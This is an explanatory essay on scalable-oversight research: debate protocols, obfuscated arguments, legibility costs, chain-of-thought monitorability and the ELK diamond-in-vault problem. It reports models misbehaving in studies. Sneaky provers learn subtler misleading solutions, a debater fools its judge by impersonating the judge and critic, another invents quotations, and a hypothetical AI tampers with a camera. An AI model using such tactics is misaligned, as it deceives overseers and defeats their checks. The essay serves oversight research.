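A commenter on Barnes and Christiano's post proposed perhaps the most explicit legibility rule for debate so far. Before the debate, each debater writes out a detailed argument in language the judge understands, then reads the opponent's. During the debate, each may quote short passages from the opponent's text. If one debater quotes a statement and says that nothing supports it, the other has to answer with the sentences that do. The commenter expected that an honest debater would always find a contradiction or an unsupported statement.

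The reply was that this does work, and is close to how the researchers imagined running debate in practice. But it works only for questions where the argument is short enough for the debaters to write out in full in the judge's language. Longer arguments take longer to write, so debaters limited to polynomial time still can't get beyond MA.

The doubly-efficient protocol of Brown-Cohen and colleagues has the same limitation, because its debaters must write out the entire argument in a form humans can judge. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* explains that for a large software change, they would have to document how and why every part of the code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance.

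The full argument, written in terms humans can follow, could be far longer than the AI system's own reasoning. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* gives the example of a language model that has learned a quick rule of thumb from its training data. Justifying the rule to a person might take as many steps as the training set has items. In theory, the human version of any computation should be only polynomially longer, but that can still be too long. If the length were squared, a million steps would become a trillion.

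The natural way to save effort is to write out the AI system's short argument and expand only the step that Bob disputes. If the short argument has 1,000 steps and each takes 1,000 human steps to justify, the debaters write 2,000 steps instead of a million. This fails if Bob can't tell which of the first 1,000 steps is false, because he would have to expand them all.

### Letting Bob answer with probabilities

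In prover-estimator debate, first published in 2025, Bob doesn't have to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, divides her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, says how likely each is to be true and how they depend on one another. Alice then picks one subclaim to debate further and says whether Bob's estimate for it is too high, too low or about right. She gains if the next round shows she was right about the direction of his error, and loses if she was wrong. In the last round, a human judges the remaining claim directly.

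Suppose Alice's argument has ten steps, all of them necessary, and both debaters know that exactly one is false but not which. Bob gives each step a 90% chance of being true and says that exactly one is false, which is consistent with rejecting her conclusion. Alice can gain only by finding a step for which 90% is clearly wrong, and she doesn't know of one, so Bob can win without locating the mistake. Brown-Cohen and Irving compare this to reviewing code crammed into one giant function, where the reviewer can be confident that there are bugs without being able to point to any.

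*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* proves that for any strategy Alice uses, Bob has one that does this well on average without much more computation than hers. The bound on his computation includes a factor of 8 to the power q, where q is the number of subclaims per round. This factor is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten, so the guarantee is practical only if Alice divides her claims into a few parts at a time. The proof also uses the true answers to construct Bob's strategy. Nobody would have those answers in practice, so developers would have to rely on training to find it.

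Suppose Alice is honest, all ten steps are true, and Bob is lying. He can give the same estimates as before. Each is only ten percentage points too low, but together they are enough to get a true conclusion rejected. The protocol can't distinguish this case from the previous one, so it guarantees a win only for honest arguments that are stable. An argument is ρ-stable if errors of at most ε in the probability of each subclaim change the conclusion with probability at most ρε. If all ten steps are necessary, ρ is 10, so errors of ten points can change the conclusion with probability 1. If the conclusion needs only a majority of the subclaims and two-thirds of them are true, ρ is 4 regardless of the number of subclaims. The honest prover's guaranteed payoff falls as ρ rises, and each level of the debate reduces it by another factor of ρ.

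This definition dates from July 2026. The original preprint defined stability differently, which led to an error in its main theorem. Three later co-authors found and fixed the error.

If an argument is unstable, the protocol remains sound but may reject a true answer. Completeness also requires the honest prover to know the right answer to every subclaim that could arise. In her comments on the 2025 version, Barnes praised the mathematics but didn't think it solved the examples in the original post. She had always seen obfuscation as a problem of completeness, because a judge can avoid being fooled if it ignores every argument that might be obfuscated. She also thought the honest debaters in the physics experiments might have done better with several independent lines of evidence, which would have made their arguments more stable.

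### Checking a few subclaims at random

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Alice divides her claim into subclaims and says which are true. Bob calculates the fractional block sensitivity, ρ, from the structure of her argument. If ρ is above an agreed limit, Alice loses immediately. Otherwise Bob picks a subclaim at random, using probabilities from the same calculation, and the debate continues on that subclaim until a human can judge what is left.

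Suppose a claim is true if most of 99 published papers are sound and support it, and Alice says that 66 do. If the claim is false, at most 49 do, so she must be wrong about at least 17 of the 66. Bob doesn't have to know which ones, because if he picks one of the 66 at random, he has at least a one in four chance of picking a paper she is wrong about. But if Alice says that exactly 50 papers support the claim, a single bad one could overturn it, and Bob would have to check all 50 to be sure. The protocol lets him reject that argument as too sensitive.

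When Alice's answer is false, one run of a debate with d levels exposes her with probability at least 1/ρᵈ. A three-level debate that splits each claim into 99 subclaims has 970,299 final claims. If ρ is 4, the chance of exposing her is at least 1 in 64 per run, and about 190 runs are enough to catch her 95% of the time. If every subclaim is necessary, ρ is 99 and the chance per run can be as low as 1 in 970,299.

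The coin-toss argument is just as bad for its size. Each split produces two claims that both have to be true, so ρ is only 2, but after ten splits Bob has a 1 in 1,024 chance of reaching the false claim, no better than if he picked one of the 1,024 claims at random.

Unlike prover-estimator debate, this protocol works for each question rather than only on average, and honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it uses human judgement only by asking questions and receiving answers, because any such protocol needs a number of judgements that grows in proportion to ρᵈ. To get around this, a protocol would have to exploit some known structure in how people judge. Researchers in other areas of complexity theory exploit structure by reading the code of the procedure they are checking, which isn't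 possible with a human judge.

Barnes and Christiano had informally reached much the same conclusion in 2020. They thought people could trust an argument only if it was small enough for random checking to find a single flaw, or robust enough that only many flaws could make it wrong. They also believed that many important decisions can't be justified by either kind of argument.

### Knowledge that comes from experience

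These protocols assume that the AI system's advantage lies in computation. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) argue that it more likely lies in knowing facts about the world that people haven't learned. Even a very capable system probably can't solve the hardest cases of intractable problems. If AlphaFold, a program that predicts protein shapes, seems to solve such a problem, it has probably learned something about the proteins that actually occur.

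Their theorems are about training rather than obfuscation. Earlier theory mostly treats the judge's standards as known, but here the debaters must learn them from verdicts and never see the true answers. In one constructed example, almost every question has the answer "no", but a debater can defend "no" only by choosing the right one of two arguments, and earlier questions give no clue which one. A debater who knows the answer can therefore still lose half the time. Opposed debaters who use worst-case optimal strategies may answer half the questions wrongly, while cooperating debaters make at most one mistake. But the cooperating debaters share the goal of finding the truth, and debate is meant for systems that may not have that goal.

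The judge's mistakes can also multiply the debaters' mistakes in training. If debaters with a perfect judge would make d mistakes before learning the right answers, k wrong verdicts can force them to make a number proportional to k × d. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the true labels apart from k errors, the total is k plus a term that grows more slowly. Under a legibility rule, a judge who often misjudges long arguments in plain words could therefore do much more damage in training than you would expect from the error rate.

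A model may learn some things that no suitable argument can support. Barnes mentions a model that learns to translate between two languages without seeing any translated text. It may be right about what a sentence means, but its reasons are spread over everything it has read. Jacob Pfau, a co-author of the 2025 safety case, suggested testing debate on a similar judgement. The debaters see a textbook's proof of a theorem and argue over whether it uses some other theorem, while the judge can't see the proof. Since several correct proofs may exist, the debaters have to argue about which would be most natural. Pfau was unsure what independent evidence would look like in this debate.

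A track record can satisfy the stability condition when the expert's reasons can't. If a doctor who sees at a glance that a patient is seriously ill claims to have been right in 66 of 99 similar cases, the numbers are the same as for the published papers. Bob can therefore check a few cases at random without understanding how the doctor judges them. But the argument also assumes that the new patient resembles the old ones. If that assumption is false, adding more past cases doesn't help, and the only reason to believe it may be the doctor's own sense of which cases are alike.

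## What training for legibility has cost in accuracy

The legibility tax is the accuracy a model loses when developers train it to give answers that others can check. In the 2024 OpenAI experiment that popularized the term, the model improved only half as much as it could have if trained on correctness alone. Later work suggests that a model can avoid much of this loss by solving the problem first and then explaining the solution. But every experiment so far has used problems that people already knew how to solve.

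### When only the answer counts

In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) first trained a model from the GPT-4 family on grade-school word problems, rewarding it for correct final answers but not for clear solutions. The model became much more accurate, but its solutions grew longer because it solved each problem in several ways. Late in training, they were largely unintelligible even when the answer was right.

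The researchers then asked contractors to judge whether solutions were correct, with 45 seconds for each and no calculator or scratch paper. Most adults could solve these problems given enough time, so the time limit simulated a gap in ability. The contractors reliably distinguished correct from incorrect solutions that the model had written before this training. They were slower and less accurate on later solutions, especially for problems the model itself often got wrong. They made nearly twice as many errors, according to OpenAI's summary of the work, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024).

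### A small verifier and a sneaky prover

To keep solutions readable, Kirchner and colleagues had a large model, the prover, write solutions for a small model, the verifier, to score. The verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's pretraining compute. For each problem, the prover was randomly assigned to write either a correct solution (the helpful role) or an incorrect one (the sneaky role) that the verifier would accept.

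Training went in rounds, each with two stages:

1. The researchers trained a fresh copy of the verifier on correct and incorrect solutions from the original prover and the provers of earlier rounds.
2. They trained a fresh copy of the prover, in both roles, to convince that verifier.

A trick that fooled the verifier in one round therefore became a training example for the next verifier.

The prover's reward depended on its role and the verifier's score. The researchers sampled several solutions to the same problem and subtracted the average score from each solution's score. Any solution that scored no better than average received −1. A solution that beat the average by 0.8 received 0.8 if it suited the prover's role and −0.8 if it didn't. In the helpful role, a convincing wrong answer was therefore penalized as much as an equally convincing right answer was rewarded.

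A simpler reward, which gave the verifier's score to any solution that suited the role and a fixed penalty to any other, worked less well. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that it led the helpful and sneaky solutions to develop different writing styles, which the verifier could learn to recognise instead of the mistakes. Under this reward, a very small classifier could easily tell the two kinds of solution apart throughout training. Under the main reward, it could do so by the end of the first round but did no better than chance in the last. A human judge could likewise learn to rely on style and trust any argument that looks clear.

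The sneaky solutions became more subtle during training. In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, which makes him 45. In the first round, the sneaky prover set the problem up correctly but wrote that 5 × 9 is 36. By the third round, it multiplied Aliya's age by five instead of three, which made Shawna 15 and her father 75. The arithmetic in the later solution is right and every word is familiar, so a reader can find the mistake only by rereading the question.

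### Half the improvement

By the end of training, contractors judged the helpful prover's solutions as accurately as the original model's, and the prover solved more problems than the original. According to OpenAI, the prover's accuracy rose half as much as with training for correctness alone. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts final accuracy at 60% for the helpful prover and 80% with training for correctness alone. Training for legibility therefore gave up about 20 percentage points of accuracy, and the original model must have started at roughly 40%.

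The evidence that helpful solutions stayed legible is fairly good. It comes from 15,983 judgements by 75 contractors, minus four whom the researchers excluded for doing no better than chance. The researchers also excluded problems that the model always or never solved, about a third in each round, so the results mostly concern problems of medium difficulty.

Contractors became worse at spotting the flaws in sneaky solutions over successive rounds, even as the verifier became harder to fool. This evidence is weaker because it comes from a pilot with ten contractors, who saw the rounds in order over a month and may have been learning or getting tired. If the result holds up, the training makes honest solutions clearer but also makes the model better at misleading people.

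Kirchner and colleagues thought their measurement might overstate the accuracy lost to legibility training. The prover reasoned in the same text that the verifier read, so pressure to write clearly may have made its reasoning worse. They suggested letting one model reason in any form and training a second to turn the result into a readable justification. They could also have stopped the correctness-only training earlier, when the model was less accurate but easier to follow, though they knew of no principled way to choose when.

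### Solving first and translating afterwards

Kim and Lee tried the two-model approach. They trained a solver for correctness alone, then left it unchanged. They trained a second model, the translator, to rewrite the solver's work for a small verifier. In its faithful role, the translator had to keep the solver's final answer, even if that answer was wrong. In its sneaky role, it had to argue for an incorrect answer, and the researchers gave it the correct one to avoid.

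The faithful translator's reward also discouraged it from making the solver's mistakes look convincing. Among translations that the verifier scored above average, a more convincing one received a higher reward if the solver was right and a lower reward if the solver was wrong.

On a test of 1,024 grade-school problems, the untrained model got 9.6% right and the trained solver got 57.0%. With the translator added, the score was 56.9%, one problem fewer. A model trained in a game like OpenAI's, where the same model solves and explains, got 22.3%, almost 35 points below the solver.

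Kim and Lee tested faithfulness by comparing final answers, which matched 99.8% of the time. A translator could pass this test by throwing away the solver's reasoning and writing a new argument for the same number. That is acceptable if the judge only needs to check the answer, as with the Jacobian counterexample, but such a translation would not show how the solver reached that answer.

The experiment is better evidence that the solutions kept their accuracy than that they became legible. Kim and Lee used no human judges, though they observed that the translations generally became shorter and more structured. A preliminary attempt with an even smaller verifier improved the translations little. The solver and translator were also versions of Llama-2-7b-chat, a small model from 2023.

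The comparison may also exaggerate the benefit of a separate translator. The model that had to solve and explain at once could not reason privately before writing its solution, which Kim and Lee say could be another main cause of the tax. If so, a developer could remove much of the tax by giving the model a private scratchpad.

### Rules for the argument also affect the answer

In OpenAI's game, the prover earns a low reward for a correct answer it can't explain clearly, so it may learn to give a different answer. In Kim and Lee's game, the translator explains the solver's answer but can't change it, so accuracy can hardly fall even when the explanation is poor.

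A legibility rule may instead reduce how many correct answers the judge accepts. Suppose the solver gets 57 problems out of 100 right, but the translator can convince the judge of only 40 of those answers. The system's accuracy is still 57%, but someone who acts only on accepted answers benefits from just 40 of the correct ones. Kim and Lee's accuracy figures count every correct answer, whether or not the verifier accepted it. They therefore rule out a drop in the number of correct answers, but they don't measure how much completeness a legibility rule might sacrifice.

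This separation is hard to reproduce when training debaters, because Kim and Lee's solver learned from an answer key, while debaters learn only from the judge's verdict. A developer could train a solver on problems with known answers and hope its ability carries over to other problems, but would need other evidence that it did.

### Debate compared with an answer key

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, published by Google DeepMind researchers in August 2026, measures how far training on a judge's verdicts falls short of training on known answers. The maths problems it uses resemble those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong school students. The same model plays Alice, who writes a solution, and Bob, who criticises it. A weaker model, the judge, then gives its verdict. Alice and Bob can both reason privately before they write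 anything for the judge.

Alice's accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% when she was trained on the judge alone and at 74.7% when she was trained through debate with Bob. Training on known answers reached 77.3%. Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap, leaving 2.6 points.

After the peak, Alice's accuracy stayed nearly as high with Bob, but without him she learned to fool the judge and her accuracy fell. By 60% of the way through training without Bob, almost all her solutions contained comments impersonating the judge or Bob. The judge's written assessments also shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. This later difference between training with and without Bob is the more important one because a developer without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop training.

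The results don't show how much of the remaining 2.6-point gap, if any, is a legibility tax. Some of it may come from arguments the judge couldn't follow, but a judge can also make mistakes about a clear solution. Alice and Bob shared one set of weights, so learning one role may also have interfered with learning the other. The researchers don't know why accuracy levelled off below what the answer key achieved.

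Another of their experiments, run without Bob, bears more directly on legibility. The researchers told Alice to set out her solution in numbered steps of limited length. Her accuracy peaked lower than before and then fell quickly. They speculate that following the format used capacity that would have gone into the mathematics. Alice could still reason privately, so a scratchpad may not prevent all the loss of accuracy from presenting an argument in a prescribed form. But she was also learning to fool this judge, so the format may not account for all of the lower peak.

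Limits on the length of Bob's criticisms had a clearer purpose. Without them, his criticisms grew longer and he won almost every debate, because the judge favoured length. The researchers solved this by penalising criticisms longer than a set limit of 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run. They acknowledge that such limits can also stop Bob from explaining a subtle error properly when a longer explanation might help the judge.

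The researchers also used the answer key to test whether Bob struggled to find mistakes or to explain them. When they rewarded him for classifying Alice's solutions as right or wrong, he learned to do it accurately. When they rewarded him for persuading the judge of the correct verdict, he improved only slowly. They suggest that the judge may have been too hard to persuade or its verdicts too noisy to learn from. Even in school-level mathematics, a debater may be able to tell whether a solution is right and still fail to convince the judge.

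A legibility rule would probably need a penalty to enforce it. The standard instructions told Bob to confirm correct solutions and criticise only important flaws, but his reward depended on the judge rejecting Alice's answer. He often conceded early in training, but later he rarely did and had started to quibble about the wording of problems. If jargon won more debates, debaters would have the same reason to ignore an instruction to use plain words.

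When the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its written response to fewer than 50 words, Bob became less honest. He routinely invented quotations from Alice's solution and easily swayed the judge. When Alice was allowed to reply, her accuracy returned almost to its level with the stronger judge, although her replies relied on capital letters and accusations as well as mathematics.

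### Whether a small model can stand in for a person

All these experiments trained models to satisfy a smaller model, in the hope that people would also find the results easier to judge. Kirchner and colleagues tested this and were surprised by how well it worked, since solutions that became easier for the small verifier to judge also became easier for their contractors. But the effect depended on the verifier's size. Training behaved similarly with verifiers that had about a thousandth to a sixtieth of the prover's compute. With a verifier as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard to read.

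The October 2026 study *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* gives a reason for caution. Its judges had to choose between two statements about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. They chose once before reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and once afterwards. These are the results for people and for several AI judges that the researchers hadn't primed with any particular belief:

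| Judge | Correct before debate | Correct after debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the changes for people, GPT-5.2 and Gemma were statistically significant. One of the AI judges did improve, so the paper's title is a little too strong. Most of the models were better judges than the people before and after the debate, probably because their training data included the relevant facts.

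But besides being accurate, a stand-in for a human judge has to find arguments convincing or confusing in roughly the same cases as a person would. Gemma, the smallest model in the table, did no better than chance when judging the debates that helped people. Training debaters to persuade Gemma might therefore reward something quite different from what helps people.

This is consistent with OpenAI's result. Kirchner and colleagues trained their verifiers on right and wrong solutions in every round, while the models in the table judged without special training. A reader can also check a word problem line by line, but has to weigh a claim about aviation history against what they already believe. Small models and people agreed on grade-school mathematics, but they may not agree on questions of this kind.

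*Trust but Verify* (2026) warns that an untrained language model acting as a verifier near the limit of its competence may also reject valid arguments or miss flaws in bad ones. The paper's strong results on graduate-level science questions came in chemistry and physics, where the verifier was competent enough to keep challenging the other model. If a small judge model can follow less than a person can, limiting debaters to what the model can follow would exclude arguments that people could have used.

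### Keeping a model's reasoning readable

*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) examines the reasoning a model writes before it answers, known as its chain of thought. The paper separates two requirements for reading this text. Legibility means a person can follow it, and coverage means it contains all the reasoning the model needed. A chain of thought that skips the difficult step could be easy to read but useless for checking the answer.

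The closest thing to a measured vocabulary rule comes from Qi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Reason in Your Language*. They asked models to reason in the user's language, which the models often failed to do, mostly falling back on English or Chinese. The researchers then started the model's reasoning for it with a sentence in the right language, saying that it would think in that language. This usually worked, but on hard questions it made the answers less accurate. The table gives averages over eleven languages for the two largest models:

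| Model | Questions | Reasoning in the requested language | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled-R1 32B | AIME | 46.3% → 97.9% | 25.5% → 17.0% |
| Distilled-R1 32B | Graduate-level science | 42.3% → 96.6% | 40.3% → 33.4% |
| Distilled-R1 32B | Grade-school mathematics | 94.0% → 98.8% | 70.2% → 71.7% |
| Skywork-OR1 32B | AIME | 32.9% → 95.8% | 44.8% → 29.6% |
| Skywork-OR1 32B | Graduate-level science | 32.8% → 94.7% | 53.6% → 39.8% |
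| Skywork-OR1 32B | Grade-school mathematics | 83.1% → 98.6% | 75.4% → 71.9% |

Both models lost about a third of their correct answers on the AIME problems and few or none on the grade-school ones. The loss in accuracy on easy problems may therefore poorly predict the loss on hard ones.

These losses probably occurred because the models had less practice reasoning in most of the eleven languages. Missing concepts can't be the cause, because people can do competition mathematics in any of them. Further training on as few as 100 examples in a language made a smaller model much more likely to use it, though accuracy still suffered.

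A rule may reduce accuracy less if developers apply it while the model is learning to reason. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) tested a reward for keeping to one language during reinforcement learning. Without the reward, a seven-billion-parameter model increasingly mixed languages. The reward kept its language consistent, with about the same mathematics scores and slightly lower coding scores. The two experiments used different models and tests, so it isn't clear how much of the difference is due to timing. Both rules also restrict the model's thinking, which a debate rule could leave unrestricted.

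Without such rules, better models don't reliably produce reasoning that is easier to follow. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) collected about 84,000 chains of thought from 12 models. They showed weaker models progressively more of each chain, starting from the beginning, and recorded how often the weaker models could reach the right answer. Reasoning from more accurate models tended to help the weaker models less, with a correlation of −0.39 between accuracy and helpfulness. GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate model but ranked second to last for helpfulness. However, Kimi-K2-Thinking ranked first for helpfulness and was among the four most accurate.

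That correlation compares different models, so it doesn't show how much accuracy would be lost by making any one of them more legible. Results from training experiments are mixed. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) reports only a weak link between a model's ability and how informative its reasoning is, and the link changes direction between models and subjects. In one small model, training on following instructions made the reasoning much easier to monitor but substantially reduced performance. *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility* describes models that became highly accurate at mathematics while their reasoning filled with nonsensical fragments, especially when training encouraged more random word choices.

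### Concepts that are new to everyone

None of these experiments measures how much a legibility rule reduces accuracy when an answer depends on a concept no human has. The problems came from sources such as school mathematics, competitions and science examinations, and people had written the questions and knew the answers. Almost every problem therefore had a solution that people could follow, and the model only had to find it or present its own solution in much the same way.

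With a new concept, there may be no such solution for the model to find. The tax could be close to zero if the model can teach the concept in a few minutes, or the whole value of the answer if no permitted argument works. The 20 points lost in OpenAI's experiment don't help decide between these possibilities.

The closest thing to a warning may be one of OpenAI's failed runs, in which the verifier had only a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute. Training became unstable and produced provers that were both inaccurate and hard to read. When asked for the age of Shawna's father, one prover repeatedly wrote that it would introduce "useful concepts" and concluded that he had paid 385 dollars. Kirchner and colleagues couldn't rule out badly chosen training settings as the cause. But they suspected that a verifier can be too limited to check the work at all, in which case training the prover to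 satisfy it won't produce simpler explanations.

To measure how much accuracy is lost, researchers would need a task whose answers can be graded without human judgement, such as by a laboratory test or a proof checker. They would also need good evidence that the model's advantage came from a concept people lacked. They could then compare how many correct answers the model gave when unrestricted with how many it could get a judge to accept when limited to concepts humans can follow. Chess meets the first condition, because the game itself shows who wins, and researchers have taught grandmasters concepts taken from a chess program. But the researchers measured how much the players learned, not how much worse the program would play if it could make only the moves it could explain.

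## Whether people can be taught a machine's concepts, and fast enough

A teach-first rule is useful only if people can learn the concepts an AI system relies on. The best evidence that they can comes from chess. The chess program AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, without any human chess knowledge, and plays at a superhuman level. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) extracted concepts from the program and taught them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

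### Extracting a concept from AlphaZero

AlphaZero combines a neural network, which assesses positions and suggests moves, with a search through ways the game might continue. The network represents each position internally as a long list of numbers called activations. Schut and colleagues assumed that a concept is a direction in the space of activations, so they could score how strongly the concept is present in a position by multiplying each activation by a weight and adding up the results.

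The hard part was finding the weights for a concept that nobody had identified. The researchers compared the line of play AlphaZero preferred with one that its search had rated as worse. If z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the activations after t moves of the better and worse lines, they looked for non-zero weights v such that

v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every t

The concept then scores at least as high at every step of the better line as in the worse one. Many sets of weights can meet this condition, so the researchers also kept the total size of the weights as small as possible, which makes most of them zero and removes irrelevant information. To find things AlphaZero avoids, such as losing a piece, they reversed the inequality.

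People might already know a concept found this way, or it might be useless, so the researchers applied two filters. The first was for novelty. In two of the network's later layers, positions from AlphaZero's games varied in more independent ways than positions from grandmasters' games, and the researchers kept only concepts that drew on this extra variation. The second was for teachability. The researchers showed positions that exemplified each concept to another AI agent that didn't know it, and the concept passed if the agent then improved faster at positions of that kind. Random weights produced no such improvement.

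In one of the resulting examples, White's queen and rooks are aimed at Black's weakened king. Most players would capture on h5 with a rook and press the attack. AlphaZero instead retreats the queen to c1 so that White can regroup on the other side of the board. This takes the pressure off Black's king and gives Black time to respond, but it is the only plan that keeps White's advantage.

### What the grandmasters learned

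The grandmasters first tried to solve example positions. They then saw the moves AlphaZero would have played, and then solved positions again. Schut and colleagues report that all four found more of AlphaZero's moves after the lesson. The grandmasters' comments also suggested that they understood and appreciated the plans behind the moves.

The researchers call this a proof of concept from a preliminary study, which seems right. The study had only four players and compared each one's results with their own earlier results. Some of the improvement could have come from getting used to the exercise, or from learning that the answer was often a quiet move they would normally reject. Because of the teachability filter, the grandmasters also saw only concepts that had already proved easy to teach, at least to another program. The study therefore shows that some of AlphaZero's new concepts can be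 taught, but not what share of them.

The pupils were also unusually well prepared. Schut and colleagues chose champions because of the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's idea that people learn best from tasks they can do with help but not alone. AlphaZero's concepts might be learnable with help for a world champion but far too hard for a club player. A developer who wanted judges for debates about biology might have to recruit leading biologists, who are scarce.

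It also isn't clear how foreign these concepts were to the grandmasters. Schut and colleagues say the concepts often combine known chess ideas in ways that go against traditional human principles. People have firm expectations about which ideas matter in which positions, and AlphaZero developed its own. The grandmasters may have learned new uses for familiar ideas, which is much easier than learning an idea with no familiar parts.

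The lesson consisted of examples, with no definitions. The researchers found the concepts difficult to label without oversimplifying them, and their rough label for the queen retreat is dynamic manoeuvres that span the board. A debater would struggle to win an argument with a label that vague. But a judge who has learned from examples may recognise when a concept applies without being able to define it, and a debater could test this by giving the judge new cases. Such a test is easy to mark in chess, where a much stronger player supplies the answers, but in a debate the answers would come from a system whose honesty is in question.

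### Giving the concept a name

Schut and colleagues could teach chess champions without words because champions are good at picking up patterns from positions. They thought other subjects might need new language. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) proposes coining words for machine concepts that people need to learn and for human concepts that people want to teach machines.

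Their main reason is that one word can replace a long description. The Dutch word *gezelligheid* means a sense of warmth, cosiness and sometimes friendship in company, and a speaker without the word has to spell this out every time. Hewitt and colleagues concede that existing words could probably describe any concept, but the description might be very long, as the definitions in Lean's mathematical library are when written out in full. A short name can also combine with other words, as "house" does in "houseboat" and "courthouse".

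Their other reason is that familiar words can mislead. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI found a single unit in a network that tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and called it the sentiment neuron. Hewitt and colleagues think the network's concept probably differs from human sentiment in systematic ways, which the familiar name makes easy to forget. A vocabulary rule could cause the same mistake in a debate, because a debater who had to replace a machine concept with the nearest everyday word would give the judge a term that sounds clear but differs slightly in meaning from the original concept.

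A judge who is given a new word at least knows that there is something to learn. But Hewitt and colleagues point out that people can refer to a concept without understanding it, and that a new word succeeds only if the learner can grasp what it means.

### Asking a model what its new word means

In later experiments, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, taught new words to Gemma-3-4B, a small language model from Google. They added one word to the model's vocabulary and trained only the numbers that represent it, using 2,100 examples that each paired a request for a particular kind of answer with a suitable reply. They then asked the model what the word meant.

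One word stood for single-sentence answers. When the researchers asked the model for synonyms, its list included "lack", which they at first took for a failure, according to *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, a blog post about the work. But when they asked the original model to "give me a lack answer", its average reply fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. Asked for a "lack" recipe for tiramisu, Gemma listed mascarpone, coffee and ladyfingers and added "Repeat." The word also shortened replies from Gemini 2.5 Flash, a larger Google model, from a median of 37 sentences to 4.

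Hewitt and colleagues call "lack" a machine-only synonym because two models respond to it as if it meant "brief", which no English speaker would guess. They also tested the model's explanations by replacing the new word in a request with each explanation and measuring the effect. The table shows how much of the gap between the model's normal answers and the training examples each version closed. Figures above 100% mean the answers overshot the examples.

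| Concept behind the new word | New word | Long description | First synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Flattering answers | 103% | 100% | 17% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 13% |
| Frequent use of the word "like" | 103% | 32% | 2% |
| Average of seven concepts | 92% | 83% | 25% |

The long descriptions did well on average. A stronger model wrote them by summarising Gemma's answers to twelve questions about the word. But the test measures whether a description works on the *model*, and a description can pass while telling people nothing, as "lack" shows. A judge would need a different test, such as sorting new answers into those that fit the concept and those that don't.

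Some synonyms probably had little to do with the concept. Training for each new word started from the numbers for an existing word, and the new word for frequent use of "like" started from "single". The model's synonyms for the trained word were "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single". It seems to have described the starting word, and its synonyms included almost nothing of what the new word had come to mean.

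In *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025) repeated the method with another small model, Mistral 7B. A new word for short answers cut the average length from 303 words to 53, about as much as a plain English instruction did. For answers suited to children, the plain instruction worked better than the new word. When the researchers asked the model what the child-friendly word meant, it sometimes replied with other made-up words, including "mutexpoitary" and "poornessily". They suspect it was trying and failing to repeat the trained word. A debater who explained one unknown term with another would not help the judge understand it.

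People already had good words for nearly all the concepts in these experiments. The closest to an exception was "likely", which Hewitt and colleagues used for answers that a stronger Gemini model would assign a higher probability than a reference answer. This definition fits in a sentence but doesn't describe what such answers look like. After training on the new word, Gemma produced them 67% of the time, compared with 28% when the researchers showed it a few examples instead. Although Gemma learned to use the word fairly well, nobody tested whether a person could.

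### The diamond and the camera

The strongest argument that teaching can't keep pace comes from the Alignment Research Center. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The system predicts what the camera would show after each of many possible sequences of actions, then carries out one whose predicted video looks good to people. Some of these sequences protect the diamond, but others swap it for a fake or tamper with the camera and produce a video that looks just as good.

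To predict the video correctly, the system has to account for the tampering, so in some sense it contains information about the tampering. The researchers want to train a part of the system, called the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?"

This question and its answer would both satisfy any vocabulary rule. But the tampering might rely on physics that no human knows, using some property of transistors to corrupt the camera's memory in conditions that look harmless. The honest side in a debate would then have to support a familiar conclusion with entirely unfamiliar evidence.

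The obvious way to get truthful answers about cases people don't fully understand is to train the reporter on cases they do, but two very different reporters would do equally well in this training. A direct translator puts the system's internal information about the diamond into human terms. A human simulator predicts what a person watching the video would believe and gives that as its answer. Their answers differ only when a person would be fooled, and the training contains no such cases.

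Teaching people to understand the vault better could help them label more cases correctly, including some that would have fooled them before. A reporter that copied their earlier beliefs would get those cases wrong.

### When explaining costs more than learning

The first teaching strategy is to have AI assistants help people understand more. The assistants could propose hypotheses, run experiments and explain the results, speeding up everything people normally do to learn about the world. Christiano and colleagues call this "doing science" in a broad sense. To give the strategy its best chance, they assume that debate or a similar method has made the assistants honest and capable.

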